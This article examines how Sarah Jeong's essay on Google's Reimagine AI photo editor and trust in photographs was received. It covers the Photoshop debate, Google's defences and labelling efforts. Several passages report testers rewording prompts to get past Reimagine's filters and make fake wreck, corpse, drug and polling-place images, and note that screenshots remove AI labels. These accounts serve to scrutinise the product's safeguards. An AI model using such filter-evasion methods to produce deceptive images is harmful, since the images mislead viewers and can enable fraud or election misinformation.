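# The reception of Sarah Jeong's essay on AI photo editing and trust in photographs

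## What Jeong argued and what prompted it

The Verge, an American technology news site, published Sarah Jeong's essay on photography and artificial intelligence, "No one's ready for this", on 22 August 2024. Jeong, a features editor at the site, is also a lawyer and a former member of The New York Times's editorial board, according to PEN America's short biography, *Sarah Jeong*. Google's Pixel 9 phone prompted the essay. It went on sale that week with Reimagine, a tool that changes or adds things in a photo from a typed description.

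Jeong argued that people had always assumed a photo was real unless something gave them reason to doubt it, and that AI photo editing tools would soon lead them to assume it was fake unless someone showed otherwise. Jeong called this presumption the "default assumption", and most of the dispute that followed concerns whether it would really reverse and how much would be lost if it did.

### The tool and a week of tests

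Reimagine is part of Magic Editor, the set of AI editing tools in Google Photos, Google's app for storing and editing pictures. Earlier Magic Editor tools let a user erase part of a scene or swap in a sunset sky. With Reimagine, the user opens a photo in the app, selects an object or area, and describes in text what should appear there. A few seconds later the app returns the edited photo, usually with lighting, shadows and perspective that match the original. Google (2024) announced the feature on 13 August and suggested using it on grass, skies, trees and indoor decor. Information Age (2024) reported that it can change most things in a photo but not people.

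Allison Johnson, a senior reviewer at The Verge, spent a week with a few colleagues testing what else the tool would add. In *Google's AI ‘Reimagine’ tool helped us add wrecks, disasters, and corpses to our photos*, Johnson described getting car wrecks, smoking bombs in public places, drug paraphernalia, and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses. Some of these took almost no effort. Others, including the covered bodies, required careful wording to get past Google's filters, which Johnson acknowledged broke Google's rules for the tool. Chris Welch, also at The Verge, said an edit took about five seconds and called the necessary prompts "surprisingly straightforward".

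The results were good but uneven. Jeong later recalled an alligator in a deli that looked excellent except for a slightly wrong shadow, and admitted that some of the pictures would not have fooled a careful viewer. The photography site PetaPixel ran its own trial, adding a biplane to the sky above a parked truck, and similarly concluded in *Google’s Lack of AI Transparency in the Pixel 9 Pro is Downright Dangerous* (2024) that the results were imperfect but good enough to fool many people.

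Johnson found that the only trace of such an edit was a note in the metadata, the information stored in an image file alongside the picture. Taking a screenshot of the picture is enough to remove that note. When the staff posted one of their edited pictures to Instagram as a test, no AI label appeared.

PetaPixel cited Johnson's results in an article on 21 August, so the tests were public before Jeong's essay was. The Verge ran several pieces on Reimagine that week, by Johnson, Welch, Jess Weatherbed and Jeong, and much of what others wrote in reply is about the tests and doesn't mention Jeong's argument.

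### The argument, step by step

Jeong's essay grants that people have used photography to deceive for as long as it has existed, but argues that doing so used to be harder. A staged scene, a digital manipulation or a deepfake (a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) took special knowledge and tools, so "fake was the exception, not the rule", as quoted in beSpacific's *No one's ready for this*. Johnson gave the example of a convincing image of a car crash, which took a line of text with Reimagine but a year or two earlier would have taken time, expensive software and an understanding of Photoshop's layers. Whether this is a difference in kind from Photoshop became a separate dispute.

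Reimagine came with the Pixel 9, so buyers got it without looking for it, and Jeong thought it "all but certain to become the norm" on other phones. Her argument relies on that forecast because Google sells a small share of the world's phones. If Reimagine had stayed on Pixels, most of the photos people saw would still have come from phones without it. WBUR (2025), the Boston public radio station, cited shipments of about 10 million Pixels in 2023 and a reported jump in Google's share of the North American market, from 5% to nearly 13%, in the autumn after the Pixel 9 came out.

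In January 2025, WBUR reported that Samsung and Apple were releasing or developing similar technology. Together with Google, they covered more or less the whole smartphone market. But in November 2024 Jeong had said that Apple's new features were "not terribly comparable" to Reimagine, and that Google had gone ahead without safeguards that other phone makers kept. Rivals had followed Google into AI editing by then, but by Jeong's account they had not yet matched what had alarmed The Verge.

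Jeong inferred that because fakes are easy to make and widespread, "the default assumption about a photo is about to become that it's faked". This is the least secure step in the argument. Viewers can't tell how often people fake photos just from knowing that anyone can do it in seconds, and someone who sees a thousand honest snapshots for every invented car wreck would be right to go on trusting most snapshots. Jeong came closest to addressing this in the November interview, saying that a tool this easy changes how many false pictures are in circulation, but did not estimate the number.

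Jeong also distinguished this change from the suspicion that journalists already practised. Newsrooms had long worked "in a defensive crouch", checking the origin and context of every image. This routine is meant to catch exceptions, and it makes sense only while most pictures are what they appear to be. Jeong expected people to lose that default trust in photographs.

Jeong wrote that for a while a photograph had been "a shortcut to reality", a smoking gun, but argued that a true photo no longer ends an argument once viewers presume that photos are fake. Jeong predicted that people would have to settle even the most trivial disagreement as if in court, by weighing whose word is good and what other evidence there is. A photo would count for only about as much as the person vouching for it. Jeong saw a hint of the same change in a remark by Google's group product manager for the Pixel camera,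 who had told Wired that the editing tool helps people create a moment as they remember it. Jeong replied that a photograph edited to fit memory can no longer correct it.

### What the examples are for

Jeong's best-known examples are the famous photographs from Tiananmen Square, Abu Ghraib (the prison in Iraq where American soldiers photographed their abuse of detainees) and the Vietnam War ("napalm girl"). Jeong wrote that most readers will picture the same image when each event is named, and used the examples to show how deeply people trusted photographs. Nobody had to explain why these pictures mattered. When people did discuss whether images were truthful, they had to stress that a photo could *sometimes* be fake.

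Jeong also used Abu Ghraib to warn that the next such photographs would disappear under a sea of AI-made war crimes, a line that iPhoneBlog's *No one's ready for this* translated into German. This danger is separate from viewers rejecting a real picture because they presume that photos are fake. With so many fakes, they may never see the real picture at all, even if their default assumption about photos hasn't changed.

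Jeong also uses phone videos of police killings to show what ordinary people could do with trusted images. Bystanders' footage, often badly shot, contradicted what the police said afterwards, and large protest movements followed. A student at the University of the Arts London, in a blog post titled *No One is ready for this*, objected that this describes the experience of privileged Americans. People with a long history of police violence behind them did not need a video to know that officers lie, the student wrote, and they judged such events by community memory and word of mouth as much as by pictures. This is a fair correction to any claim that "everyone" trusted photographs in the same way. It weakens Jeong's conclusion less, because the videos had to persuade people who had believed the police, and Jeong expected those people to lose their trust in footage.

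### The landlord and the leaking roof

Three months later Jeong restated the argument on *Marketplace Tech*, an American public radio programme, in an interview published as *In the era of AI, photos aren’t what they used to be* (Marketplace, 2024). Jeong gave a new example, in which a tenant photographs a roof leak and sends the picture to the landlord, who answers, "fake news."

The tenant's photo of the roof is in some ways a better example than the war photographs, because the tenant has no newsroom or forensic laboratory to call on. The landlord could still go and look at the roof, but the tenant has lost an easy way to make the landlord do so. The landlord can call the photo fake without believing it, because the claim no longer sounds absurd. Writers on disinformation call this advantage the liar's dividend.

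In the same interview, Jeong described someone who sees a video of a police killing and decides it must be AI-generated because that is more comfortable than thinking about it. This viewer has a new excuse to look away and gains nothing by lying to others. Jeong concluded that a change in the default does harm "even if it's possible to prove that something is real".

When asked how to prepare, Jeong recommended frank, everyday conversation about how the meaning of photographs is changing, and warned that a "knee-jerk reaction" of calling a photo fake is not helpful. This conflicts slightly with Jeong's claim a few minutes earlier that presuming a photo fake "becomes reasonable". The two are compatible if the presumption is a starting point that further evidence can overturn, and the mistake is to treat it as a verdict. Jeong did not make this distinction explicit, and the landlord would probably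 ignore it.

### Observation and forecast

Jeong and the rest of The Verge's staff had seen some of this for themselves. Reimagine took seconds to produce realistic pictures of things that had not happened. It required no editing skill, was available on a phone anyone could buy, and had filters that users could get past by rewording a request.

Jeong also predicted that rivals would offer the same thing, that viewers would come to presume photos fake, and that true photos would stop settling disputes. In August 2024 Jeong did not know whether any of this would happen. The staff had tested software, but their tests could not show how people outside the newsroom would respond to photographs afterwards. The landlord and the viewer who looks away are imagined cases that Jeong offered as plausible. The essay claimed that everyone reading in 2024 had grown up taking a photograph as true by default.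 That claim is about the past, so critics could contest it without waiting to see what happened.

### How the essay spread

The essay first spread through newsletters and one-person blogs, many of them about technology, whose writers quote a passage and add a line or two. On 23 August, NextDraft's *Picturing the Near Future* reproduced the opening without comment. In it, Jeong lists an explosion, a crashed bicycle and a cockroach in a takeaway box, then reveals that all three are fake.

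Those who did comment mostly endorsed Jeong's point about ease. The Brooks Review's *‘No one’s ready for this’* agreed "very strongly" with her remark that a phone which "just works" is usually welcome but is here the whole problem. Six Colors' *Google’s AI photo tools may be too easy and too good* also accepted her forecast. Its writer felt, as Jeong did, that trust in photos had eroded gradually for years and would soon erode suddenly. The site, which mainly covers Apple, concluded that Apple should stay out of this market altogether. A footnote conceded that photos have always been fake but added that things can still get worse.

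Pixel Envy's *Our Changing Assumptions About Photography* endorsed Jeong's claim about the default assumption. Its writer was interested in the claim because of an image of a rose growing through pavement, which the writer had felt sure was made in Photoshop but then traced to the photography section of an old contest site. The picture, from 2010, was apparently real. The writer told the story as a curiosity, but it is a small example of the error Jeong was predicting.

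Early readers disagreed about what to do about the tool. The writer Robin Rendle called it "immoral" to edit a picture to show events that never happened, arguing that the product's purpose is to deceive. A blog post that borrowed Jeong's title, *No one’s ready for this*, interpreted Rendle as implying that such editing should probably be illegal, and argued that a ban was impractical. It presented signed records of where news photographs come from, and readers finding publishers they can trust, as more promising, but acknowledged that trust in a publisher doesn't help in court.

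The trade press tended to omit Jeong's name. TechSpot's *Google's Reimagine AI tool works well, perhaps too well, so it can be easily abused* quoted the sentence about the default assumption and credited it to The Verge. It also raised the concern that other companies might be less careful than Google, the opposite of what Jeong found when comparing phones that autumn. Some of the alarm was not about the essay. On 26 August, Daring Fireball's *The ‘Reimagine’ Feature on Google’s New Pixel 9 Phones …* (2024) responded to Welch's thread of test pictures, calling the spread of the technology seemingly inevitable and the sample images disturbing.

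## Whether AI editing is Photoshop over again

Many readers responded to The Verge's coverage by saying that the worry was not new. Photographers have faked pictures since the nineteenth century, and each new tool for doing so raised the same alarm, yet photographs stayed useful. These readers argued that if trust in photographs could survive three decades of Photoshop, which Adobe released in 1990, it should survive Reimagine too.

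Jeong had already granted that people had always used photography to deceive. The objection is stronger as a point about failed predictions, because other writers had announced the end of photographic evidence decades earlier in very similar terms.

### The alarms of the 1980s

In February 1982, National Geographic's cover showed a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza. The photograph was horizontal, so the staff used a computer to move the pyramids closer together and fit the picture on a vertical page. Three years later the magazine's editor still defended the change, telling a reader that the photographer could have got the same picture by standing in a slightly different spot.

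In July 1985, the Californian magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a cover story by Brand, Kelly and Kinney called *Digital Retouching*, subtitled "The end of photography as evidence of anything". It opens with an imaginary lawyer who asks a judge to exclude a photograph of a client in a motel bed. The lawyer argues only that the photograph could be fake and that nobody can prove otherwise. In Jeong's essay, published thirty-nine years later, a landlord escapes responsibility for a leaking roof in much the same way.

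Newspaper editors were just as worried. Lasica (1989), in *Photographs that lie*, quoted George Wedding, The Sacramento Bee's director of photography, who thought that the photograph as a record of fact might be gone in "three or four years". But people still accepted photographs as records of fact in 2004, when the Abu Ghraib pictures became public, fifteen years after Wedding's warning and fourteen after Photoshop's release. Jeong uses those pictures as an example of how deeply people trusted photographs, so her essay contains some of the best evidence for the objection.

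In 2018, the libertarian magazine Reason had used this history to argue against an Atlantic article about deepfake video. Its *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* pointed out that courts still accept photographs, and explained this with Kevin Kelly's remark in the 1985 story that you can't trust the medium, only the source. Reason added that courts did lose confidence in a great deal of evidence, but because particular police officers and crime-lab employees turned out to be untrustworthy.

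In *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, Kelly (2008) thought the 1985 prediction had come true, since any child could by then do better than the $400,000 Scitex retouching machine of the 1980s. People had turned to video for proof instead, and Kelly believed amateurs could now fake that too. This was premature at best, since most of the phone videos of police killings that Jeong had in mind came later. But Kelly and Reason disagree less than they seem to, because Kelly meant a picture on its own, while Reason meant one that a known witness or institution vouches for.

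National Geographic is a good example of the second case. Its editor wrote in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016) that the pyramid cover had caused a "deserved firestorm". Photographers on assignment must now hand over their raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, so editors can check them, but a tenant who photographs a leaking roof has no picture editor to do this.

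In August 2024, Daring Fireball repeated Kelly's advice to be as wary of photos as of text and to trust sources. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* raised a difficulty with relying on sources, citing Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who trust the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2023. Kelly's advice may therefore still work, but for fewer people.

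Some readers on a discussion forum denied that the trust Jeong describes had ever existed. The essay's subheading mentions "our basic assumptions about photos capturing reality", and one reader replied, "Your assumption, not our." This reader listed the choices behind any photo, such as framing, shutter speed, focus, and the processing that turns sensor data into a viewable picture. Those choices shape what a photo shows, but they can't add something that wasn't there, such as a bomb in a subway. Another reader gave a short history that fits Jeong's argument better, in which states could fake photos first, then professionals, then experienced amateurs, and now everyone.

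### What Photoshop demanded of a forger

Jess Weatherbed, a news writer at The Verge, collected the usual objections and answered each in *Hello, you’re here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*. She called the comparison with Photoshop a "sloppy, bad-faith argument". She was addressing people who had commented on AI editing in general, and did not mention Jeong. Her test case was a picture that makes someone appear to have a drug problem. Chris Welch had made one with Reimagine by asking for a syringe of red liquid, lines of crumbled chalk, wine and rubber tubing.

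Software was the weakest of the barriers Weatherbed named. Photoshop cost $263.88 a year, but she acknowledged that free desktop editors exist. Reimagine came with the phone, so its users had nothing else to buy or install.

Someone editing by hand has the harder task of finding photographs of a syringe and powder that suit the scene, with reflections on the same side and the camera at the same height. Reimagine generates the objects from typed words, so its user doesn't need source photographs.

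A Photoshop user must then make the objects fit the picture by cutting out each one, blending its edges, correcting the colour and exposure, and adding shadows. Reimagine did this automatically, and in Welch's picture it accounted for the angle of the shot and the texture of the rug. It made mistakes, such as the shadow of Jeong's alligator, but a beginner working by hand would probably have done much worse.

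PetaPixel considered skill and time the real constraints on Photoshop editing, because people could always get around the cost. Even an unconvincing Photoshop edit takes much longer than typing a prompt. Reimagine removes both constraints, apart from the occasional need to reword a request.

PetaPixel ran this article on 22 August 2024, the same day as Jeong's essay, and did not mention her. It reached nearly the same conclusion, that people must now prove a photo is real, but held that the default assumption had already changed. It offered no evidence of what viewers assume.

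PetaPixel's comparison of Reimagine with Photoshop also left out Firefly, the AI image generator that Adobe had by then built into the program. The contrast is less sharp with Firefly included. Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Why comparing AI image editing to Photoshop downplays the risks* that AI editing is in many ways a faster, easier Photoshop. But he objected to people using the comparison to suggest that the problems are old and have been dealt with. He argued that "we hardly solved any of those problems" when the tool was only Photoshop.

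Weatherbed gave the example of GQ, which slimmed down Kate Winslet on its cover in 2003 without her knowledge. She also cited a study that found media images harmed the body image of women and girls equally whether or not a label disclosed the retouching. People did learn that magazines retouch their covers, but if that study is right, knowing it did not protect them much.

Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, named another difference, which is that experts could detect the older forgeries. This claim is doubtful, and much less well established than the difference in effort. National Geographic's director of photography told Goldberg that spotting a fake can take a lot of forensic work, and the magazine unknowingly published a doctored picture in 2010. Experts can also still catch some of the new fakes. In WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025), Hany Farid, who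 studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, said he had found an unintended trace in the Pixel 9's AI edits. He would not describe it because he didn't want Google to fix it.

### Six hundred pictures an hour

Weatherbed and PetaPixel both argued that there will be far more fakes when they take less effort to make. A rough calculation illustrates how many more there might be, though the editor's speed in it is an assumption.

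Jeong told Marketplace that a Pixel owner could produce a lie every six seconds. At that rate, one person could make 600 an hour. If a skilled Photoshop editor needs an hour for each convincing picture, making as many would take fifteen 40-hour weeks. Six seconds is surely too fast, because it leaves no time to think of a prompt or discard failures. But even if nine out of ten results were useless, the phone's owner would have 60 good fakes an hour.

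This shows how many fakes people could make, but not how many anyone would believe or how viewers would come to regard other photos. Someone who makes six hundred fakes will not find a separate audience for each one. The number of honest photos has also grown enormously, so fakes could multiply and still be a small share of what people see. But a single fake can do a lot of damage if it fits what people already suspect.

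The Photoshop years offer some evidence about whether people believe faked photographs. *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI* (Barrie, 2025), an article in The Nation, describes a 2004 picture that merged two photographs to put the presidential candidate John Kerry beside the actress and antiwar campaigner Jane Fonda. It circulated online, in newspapers and on cable television before journalists exposed it.

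Twenty years later, people fell for an altered photo of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in which the Secret Service agents were smiling. Barrie, who teaches photography at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, concluded that viewers had learned too little since the earlier fake, and blamed schools for treating the study of images as an extra. The two famous fakes are some evidence against the idea that Photoshop made the public hard to fool, but they can't establish that visual literacy stood still, because nobody counted the fakes that failed.

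Barrie suggested that the alarm over Photoshop died down because people tried early versions, found that faking a photo well was still difficult, and stopped expecting fakes everywhere. If so, photographs stayed credible partly because Photoshop was hard to use. Reimagine removes that difficulty, so critics who expect the alarm over AI editing to pass in the same way may be wrong.

### Two writers who gave ground

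Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, had set out the historical objection in detail in October 2023, when Google's Pixel 8 arrived with Magic Editor. Heer's post, *Fake It ’Til You Fake It*, went back to an 1851 photograph that Edouard Baldus had assembled from several exposures. Heer also tested a claim by Jay Peters of The Verge that edits like Google's used to take hours. Google's video showed Magic Editor removing the trampoline from under a slam dunk. Heer took a frame from the video and removed the trampoline in about ten seconds with a Photoshop feature from 2010. Heer concluded that the new tools felt different but wasn't sure that they were.

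In August 2024, Heer accepted Jeong's framing on Pixel Envy, writing that there is a key difference between what has always been possible and what is increasingly easy. Heer added that the threat that anyone could make a convincing fake was enough to do harm. If so, trust could fall even if few people used the tool to deceive.

Heer then revisited the 2023 essay in response to Weatherbed's article. In Pixel Envy's *Image Fakery in the A.I. Era*, Heer stood by most of the essay but withdrew the remark that Google had made lying only "a little bit easier". Heer wrote that this was still true of removing objects, but that adding them, as Reimagine does, had become much easier. Heer would have preferred a tool that could add only things like balloons, fireworks or a big red dog.

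This distinction explains why Heer's trampoline and Weatherbed's syringe seem to support opposite conclusions. To remove an object, the old Photoshop feature only had to fill the gap with samples from the rest of the picture. Adding a syringe by hand requires a picture of a syringe and the skill to blend it in. At ten seconds per removal, Heer could have made 360 such edits an hour, so the large advantage in the calculation above applies to additions and almost disappears for removals.

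Allison Johnson, whose tests at The Verge had started much of the alarm, made a different concession a year later. After an AI-generated video of rabbits jumping on a trampoline went viral, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how people would know what was real. He answered that even an iPhone photo is "mostly real but it's a little not", and that people's threshold for calling something real would keep moving.

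Johnson (2025) largely agreed in *Sam Altman is right and wrong about the future of photos*, writing that people's understanding of what is real had already changed when Photoshop took off. She knows how much staging and editing goes into a Vogue cover, but still accepts its picture of Sarah Jessica Parker as real.

But Johnson rejected the iPhone comparison. In five years of testing major phones, she had seen no evidence of the cameras themselves adding things that weren't there. She also expected people to keep caring whether images are real, because the rabbits are only funny if they really jumped. The photographer Andy Day made a similar argument in Fstoppers' *Sam Altman Has No Idea What a Photograph Is*. He granted that no photo was ever simply real but denied that this excuses AI images.

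Johnson did not discuss Jeong's essay, and what she and Altman described is not quite what Jeong predicted. Jeong expected viewers to presume that photos are fake, whereas Johnson's Vogue reader presumes that the photo is real but has relaxed what "real" means. *Sycophantic synthetic eyes* contains a small sign of this second change. Seo had been reading the photography critic Fred Ritchin, who interviewed National Geographic's editor two years after the pyramid cover and was astonished to hear him defend it. Ritchin's astonishment surprised Seo, because moving a pyramid to fit a cover seemed like light editing.

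### When a difference in cost is a difference in kind

Farid had no doubt that AI editing differed in kind from earlier photo editing. On WBUR, Google's Isaac Reynolds pointed out that many versions of Dorothea Lange's 1930s photograph of a migrant mother lack a thumb. Farid replied that few people had the skill to remove one. He said that eliminating every barrier was "fundamentally new" and not part of "a simple continuum".

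Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, read Weatherbed's list of barriers as an argument for reserving photo manipulation for the rich and well educated. He also thought people should never have trusted photos. Weatherbed was instead arguing that the barriers kept fakes rare, but Downes was right that they never stopped anyone with enough money. As the lawyer in the 1985 story points out, faking the motel photograph might cost a few thousand dollars, which hardly matters with so much at stake.

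Whether AI editing is Photoshop over again depends on what a fake is worth. If a photo could ruin a politician or decide a large lawsuit, someone might have paid to forge it even before AI, and careful viewers already had reason to ask where it came from. Reimagine makes such photos cheaper to forge, which is a difference of degree.

But almost nobody would have spent a few thousand dollars, or even an evening in Photoshop, to fake a stain on a ceiling. A landlord in 2010 could believe the tenant's photo without judging the tenant's honesty, because faking it wasn't worth the trouble. Once a fake takes six seconds, the landlord can rely only on the tenant's honesty. For ordinary photos like this one, the difference in money and effort does amount to a difference in kind.

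Easy editing tools don't give people a motive to lie, and most snapshots will still be genuine. The default assumption that photos are real is most likely to change first where people can gain a little from a small lie, as in rent disputes, refund requests and insurance claims. Farid told WBUR that insurers were already starting to require special apps that authenticate a photo as the customer takes it, though he did not say how much this was a response to editing on phones.

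## How Google answered its critics

Google first publicly defended Reimagine before Jeong's essay appeared, when company spokesperson Alex Moriconi sent Johnson a statement responding to The Verge's tests. Over the next two years, Google's managers and engineers defended the tool in interviews and announced new ways of labelling edited pictures. They were mostly answering questions about the phones or presenting features, rather than replying to Jeong.

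### Filters and what the user asked for

Moriconi said that Google designs its generative tools to "respect the intent of user prompts", so they may produce something offensive when a user asks for it. Google has content rules and filters to prevent abuse. Moriconi conceded that some prompts "challenge" the filters and promised that Google would keep improving them. Johnson compared breaking the terms of service, which people with bad intentions don't care about, to ringing up organic peaches as ordinary ones at a self-checkout.

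The same statement appears in 9to5Google's *Google’s Pixel Studio image generation can easily go off the rails*, which is about a different app. Pixel Studio makes whole pictures from typed descriptions, and it had produced cartoon characters in German uniforms from the Second World War, some with Nazi symbols. Moriconi's word "offend" fits those cartoons better than it fits Reimagine's edits. A filter for offensive requests would allow a picture of potholes in a street, which offends nobody and does harm only when someone passes it off as real.

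Google tightened some filters. The technology site Digital Trends had found several of the worst Pixel Studio pictures. MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024) reported that Digital Trends could no longer generate pictures of cartoon characters using cocaine after it spoke to Google. 9to5Google found the prompts blocked on its own phone but reported that some still worked for Digital Trends, and it expected a "never-ending game of whack-a-mole". A later review, *7 wild photos the Pixel 9's Reimagine feature can generate*, found that Google had also removed the most obvious ways to make something offensive with Reimagine.

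Google's filters still had gaps in late September. In *We Don't Need Google to Help "Reimagine" Election Misinformation*, written for the policy site Tech Policy Press, Naaman and Mantzarlis (2024) described a test of them. Both work at Cornell Tech and used to work at Google, Mantzarlis in trust and safety. They photographed the entrance of a New York school that serves as a polling place, then used Reimagine to scatter ballots on the ground in one version and add flames and a toxic-looking sludge in another. They got around the filters "easily", but neither they nor The Verge reported how many requests were refused, so their tests show that the filters were incomplete but not how often they worked.

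Naaman and Mantzarlis wanted filters that check the photo and the type of edit as well as the prompt. They also proposed switching Reimagine off near sensitive places such as polling stations, schools and police stations. This would block the ballot picture however the user worded the request, but it would also stop a parent from tidying up a photo taken at the school gate.

Isaac Reynolds, Google's group product manager for the Pixel camera, discussed the filters in January 2025 on *On Point*, a WBUR radio programme. The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, suggested that The Verge's pictures showed the filters were too weak. Reynolds replied that the picture with the syringe and the wine could be innocent, since many people inject prescribed medicine and might have a drink later. He argued that The Verge had made it look sinister through the context it supplied.

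He was right about the picture, but the point weakens Google's first defence. If the harm depends on a caption written afterwards, a filter can't detect it when the user makes the edit. Reynolds concluded that pictures need labels that stay with them.

### Photographs as memories

Reynolds had already offered a more ambitious defence in August 2024, in the remark to Wired that Jeong's essay discussed. He said that some edits create a moment "authentic to your memory and to the greater context", though maybe not to "a particular millisecond", as quoted in PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple’s Approach Should Have You Cheering*. Google had been describing photos in terms of memory before anyone criticised Reimagine. When the Pixel 8 came out in 2023, Johnson reported that the mission of Google Photos had changed from being a home for "all your photos and videos" to being one for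 "all your memories", a passage that the blog 512 Pixels quoted.

The remark about milliseconds is a good defence of some Pixel features. Best Take and Add Me combine pictures taken close together, so that everyone in a group has their eyes open or the photographer appears too. One Pixel owner, commenting under Slashdot's *Apple and Google Diverge on Photography Philosophy*, was happy to have such a group photo even if someone had been blinking at every instant. Everyone in the photo was there and did open their eyes. Reimagine, however, can add something that was never there.

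Another Google manager distinguished between these cases. Michael Specht, a product manager for the Pixel camera, told Domus in *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024) that AI can remove noise and blur to match what the photographer saw, and can also help people edit a picture to reflect how they experienced the scene, for instance by erasing strangers. But he called replacing a sky "a creative decision". That describes what Reimagine does more candidly, but it means giving up the claim that the result is faithful to anything.

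Specht also said that his mother would need a long tutorial to use Photoshop, and that Google wanted everyone to have such tools. Weatherbed and PetaPixel had complained about how easy the tools made editing. Specht added that Google was "clearly marking generative images as such", but in September 2024 Reimagine marked its images only in the metadata, where an ordinary viewer would not see it.

On *On Point*, Reynolds gave examples of editing a photo to fit a memory. He remembers joy and family from a holiday morning, not the coffee mug on the windowsill, so he would erase the mug before sending the photo to grandma. A honeymoon couple who felt alone at a waterfall could remove the other tourists. Johnson said in a recorded clip that a waterfall with all its tourists erased looks as if the rapture has happened, and no longer takes her back to the day. Chakrabarti imagined someone looking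 at the mug years later and remembering that it belonged to an uncle who died soon afterwards, a reminder that would be lost if the mug had been edited out.

Reynolds also said he goes hiking at sunrise to photograph places with nobody else in them. Hany Farid, the Berkeley researcher, followed him on the programme and asked why anyone would get up so early if an edit is just as good.

Farid's main objection was that family pictures are "one relatively narrow branch of photography". People also use photographs to report fires and hurricanes, to provide evidence in court, and to prosecute war crimes in The Hague. He did not object to editing a picture for relatives, but he called memory "a convenient talking point" that distracts from these other uses. Reynolds had not claimed that an edited photo would make good evidence, but people take family pictures and evidence with the same phone, and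 a stranger who sees a picture online can't tell which the owner meant it to be.

Other phone makers defined a photograph differently. When The Verge asked Jon McCormack, Apple's vice president of camera software engineering, about Google's view in September 2024, he said a photo is "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened". Patrick Chomet, Samsung's head of customer experience, had said that "there is no such thing as a real picture", because a sensor always creates a reproduction of the scene. PetaPixel presented these statements alongside Reynolds's and urged photographers to cheer for Apple, while noting that sceptics might attribute Apple's principles to its slower progress in AI.

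Chomet's argument has the same gap as the forum reader's, since processing sensor data doesn't add a bomb to a photo of a subway. McCormack's definition does exclude the added bomb. In other ways it is closer to Google's than PetaPixel acknowledged, because McCormack was also thinking of private life, with examples such as a fancy coffee, a child's first steps and a parent's last breath. He and Reynolds disagreed about whether a keepsake has to show what happened, and neither definition has much to do with news or courts.

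In August 2026 Reynolds told The Verge that a growing number of people want photos that feel "more authentic or traditional, by their definition", a remark Gruber quoted on the blog Daring Fireball. Reynolds was introducing Camera Looks, a set of processing styles for the new Pixel 11. The styles change a picture's grain, sharpness and colour, but a photo that uses them can still contain an invented car crash.

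### What the labels can and can't do

Google's third defence was that viewers would be able to find out that a photo had been edited. In August 2024 the company told PetaPixel that Magic Editor adds metadata that follows a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The standard has a field that records how an image was made. IPTC explained that in a picture made with Google's Gemini model, this field holds a code for AI-generated media, and another holds the credit "Made with Google AI". Any app can read the fields and display a label.

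At first, even Google's own app didn't show that a photo had been edited with AI. PetaPixel found no mention of AI in the "info" tab for an edited picture. Fisher (2024), in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos*, announced on 24 October that from the following week the app would show when someone had edited a photo with Google AI, next to details such as the file name. Google had not changed the metadata, only made it easier to see. Maginative's *Google Photos Adds Metadata with AI Edit Labels* pointed out that people who saw the picture on social media or in a message might still not know it had been edited with AI.

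Farid made the more damaging objection on *On Point*, saying that all the social media platforms, including Google's, strip metadata from pictures when users upload them. The platforms keep the information on their own servers, but people who see the post don't get it. Anyone can also deliberately remove metadata with common software. Chakrabarti mentioned Instagram as a possible exception because it has an "AI info" label, but the label had not appeared on The Verge's test picture. PetaPixel attributed this to Instagram checking for a different kind of record from the one Google was using.

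Chakrabarti asked Reynolds whether Google would put a visible watermark on edited pictures, as Naaman and Mantzarlis had wanted. Samsung already did so. Reynolds called it an "awkward watermark slapped on top" and preferred that every platform display the metadata, but said Google would listen if customers kept asking.

On 6 February 2025, twenty-four days after the broadcast, Google began adding an invisible watermark called SynthID to Reimagine edits. Google already used SynthID on pictures made entirely by its AI. The watermark is a pattern in the image itself that software can detect, so unlike metadata, it may survive a screenshot. Google acknowledged in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to mark. Viewers also have to be suspicious enough to check for the watermark.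 Finding none proves little, because a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one.

Google introduced Content Credentials with the Pixel 10 in August 2025 as a way to verify authentic photographs. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how they work. When someone takes a picture, the phone attaches a record of how it was made and signs it with a secret key stored in a security chip. Google issues a certificate for the key after checking that the request comes from a genuine phone and camera app. If anyone later tampers with the picture or its record, the signature no longer matches. Each key signs only one photo, so nobody can compare keys to link an anonymous picture to its photographer. When a user edits a photo with AI in Google Photos, the app adds the edit to the record, or starts a record if the photo had none.

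Lynch and Hanna, who wrote the post for Google, explained why the company signs every photo and not just the AI edits. Research had found that when only AI pictures have labels, people wrongly conclude that pictures without labels are real. This "implied truth effect" counts against the labels Google had relied on until then. Google now wanted to divide pictures into those with proof of how they were made and those without. That moves viewers some way towards the default assumption Jeong predicted, since they are expected to stop presuming that an unlabelled photo is real. But calling a photo "unproven" is milder than calling it "fake", and almost every photo taken before 2025 is unproven in this sense.

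A signed record can be lost like any other metadata, which leaves the picture unproven. The signature also doesn't show whether someone staged the scene. Lynch and Hanna wrote that Content Credentials are "not the sole solution" and depend on other companies adopting them.

Some of that adoption came in 2026. In May, Google extended Content Credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 (jetstream.blog, 2026). Google also announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) that Instagram would start labelling photos and videos that carry a camera's credentials. Such labels help people with true pictures more than they expose false ones, but they partly answer Farid, because a platform that reads the credentials on upload and shows its own label doesn't need to pass on the metadata.

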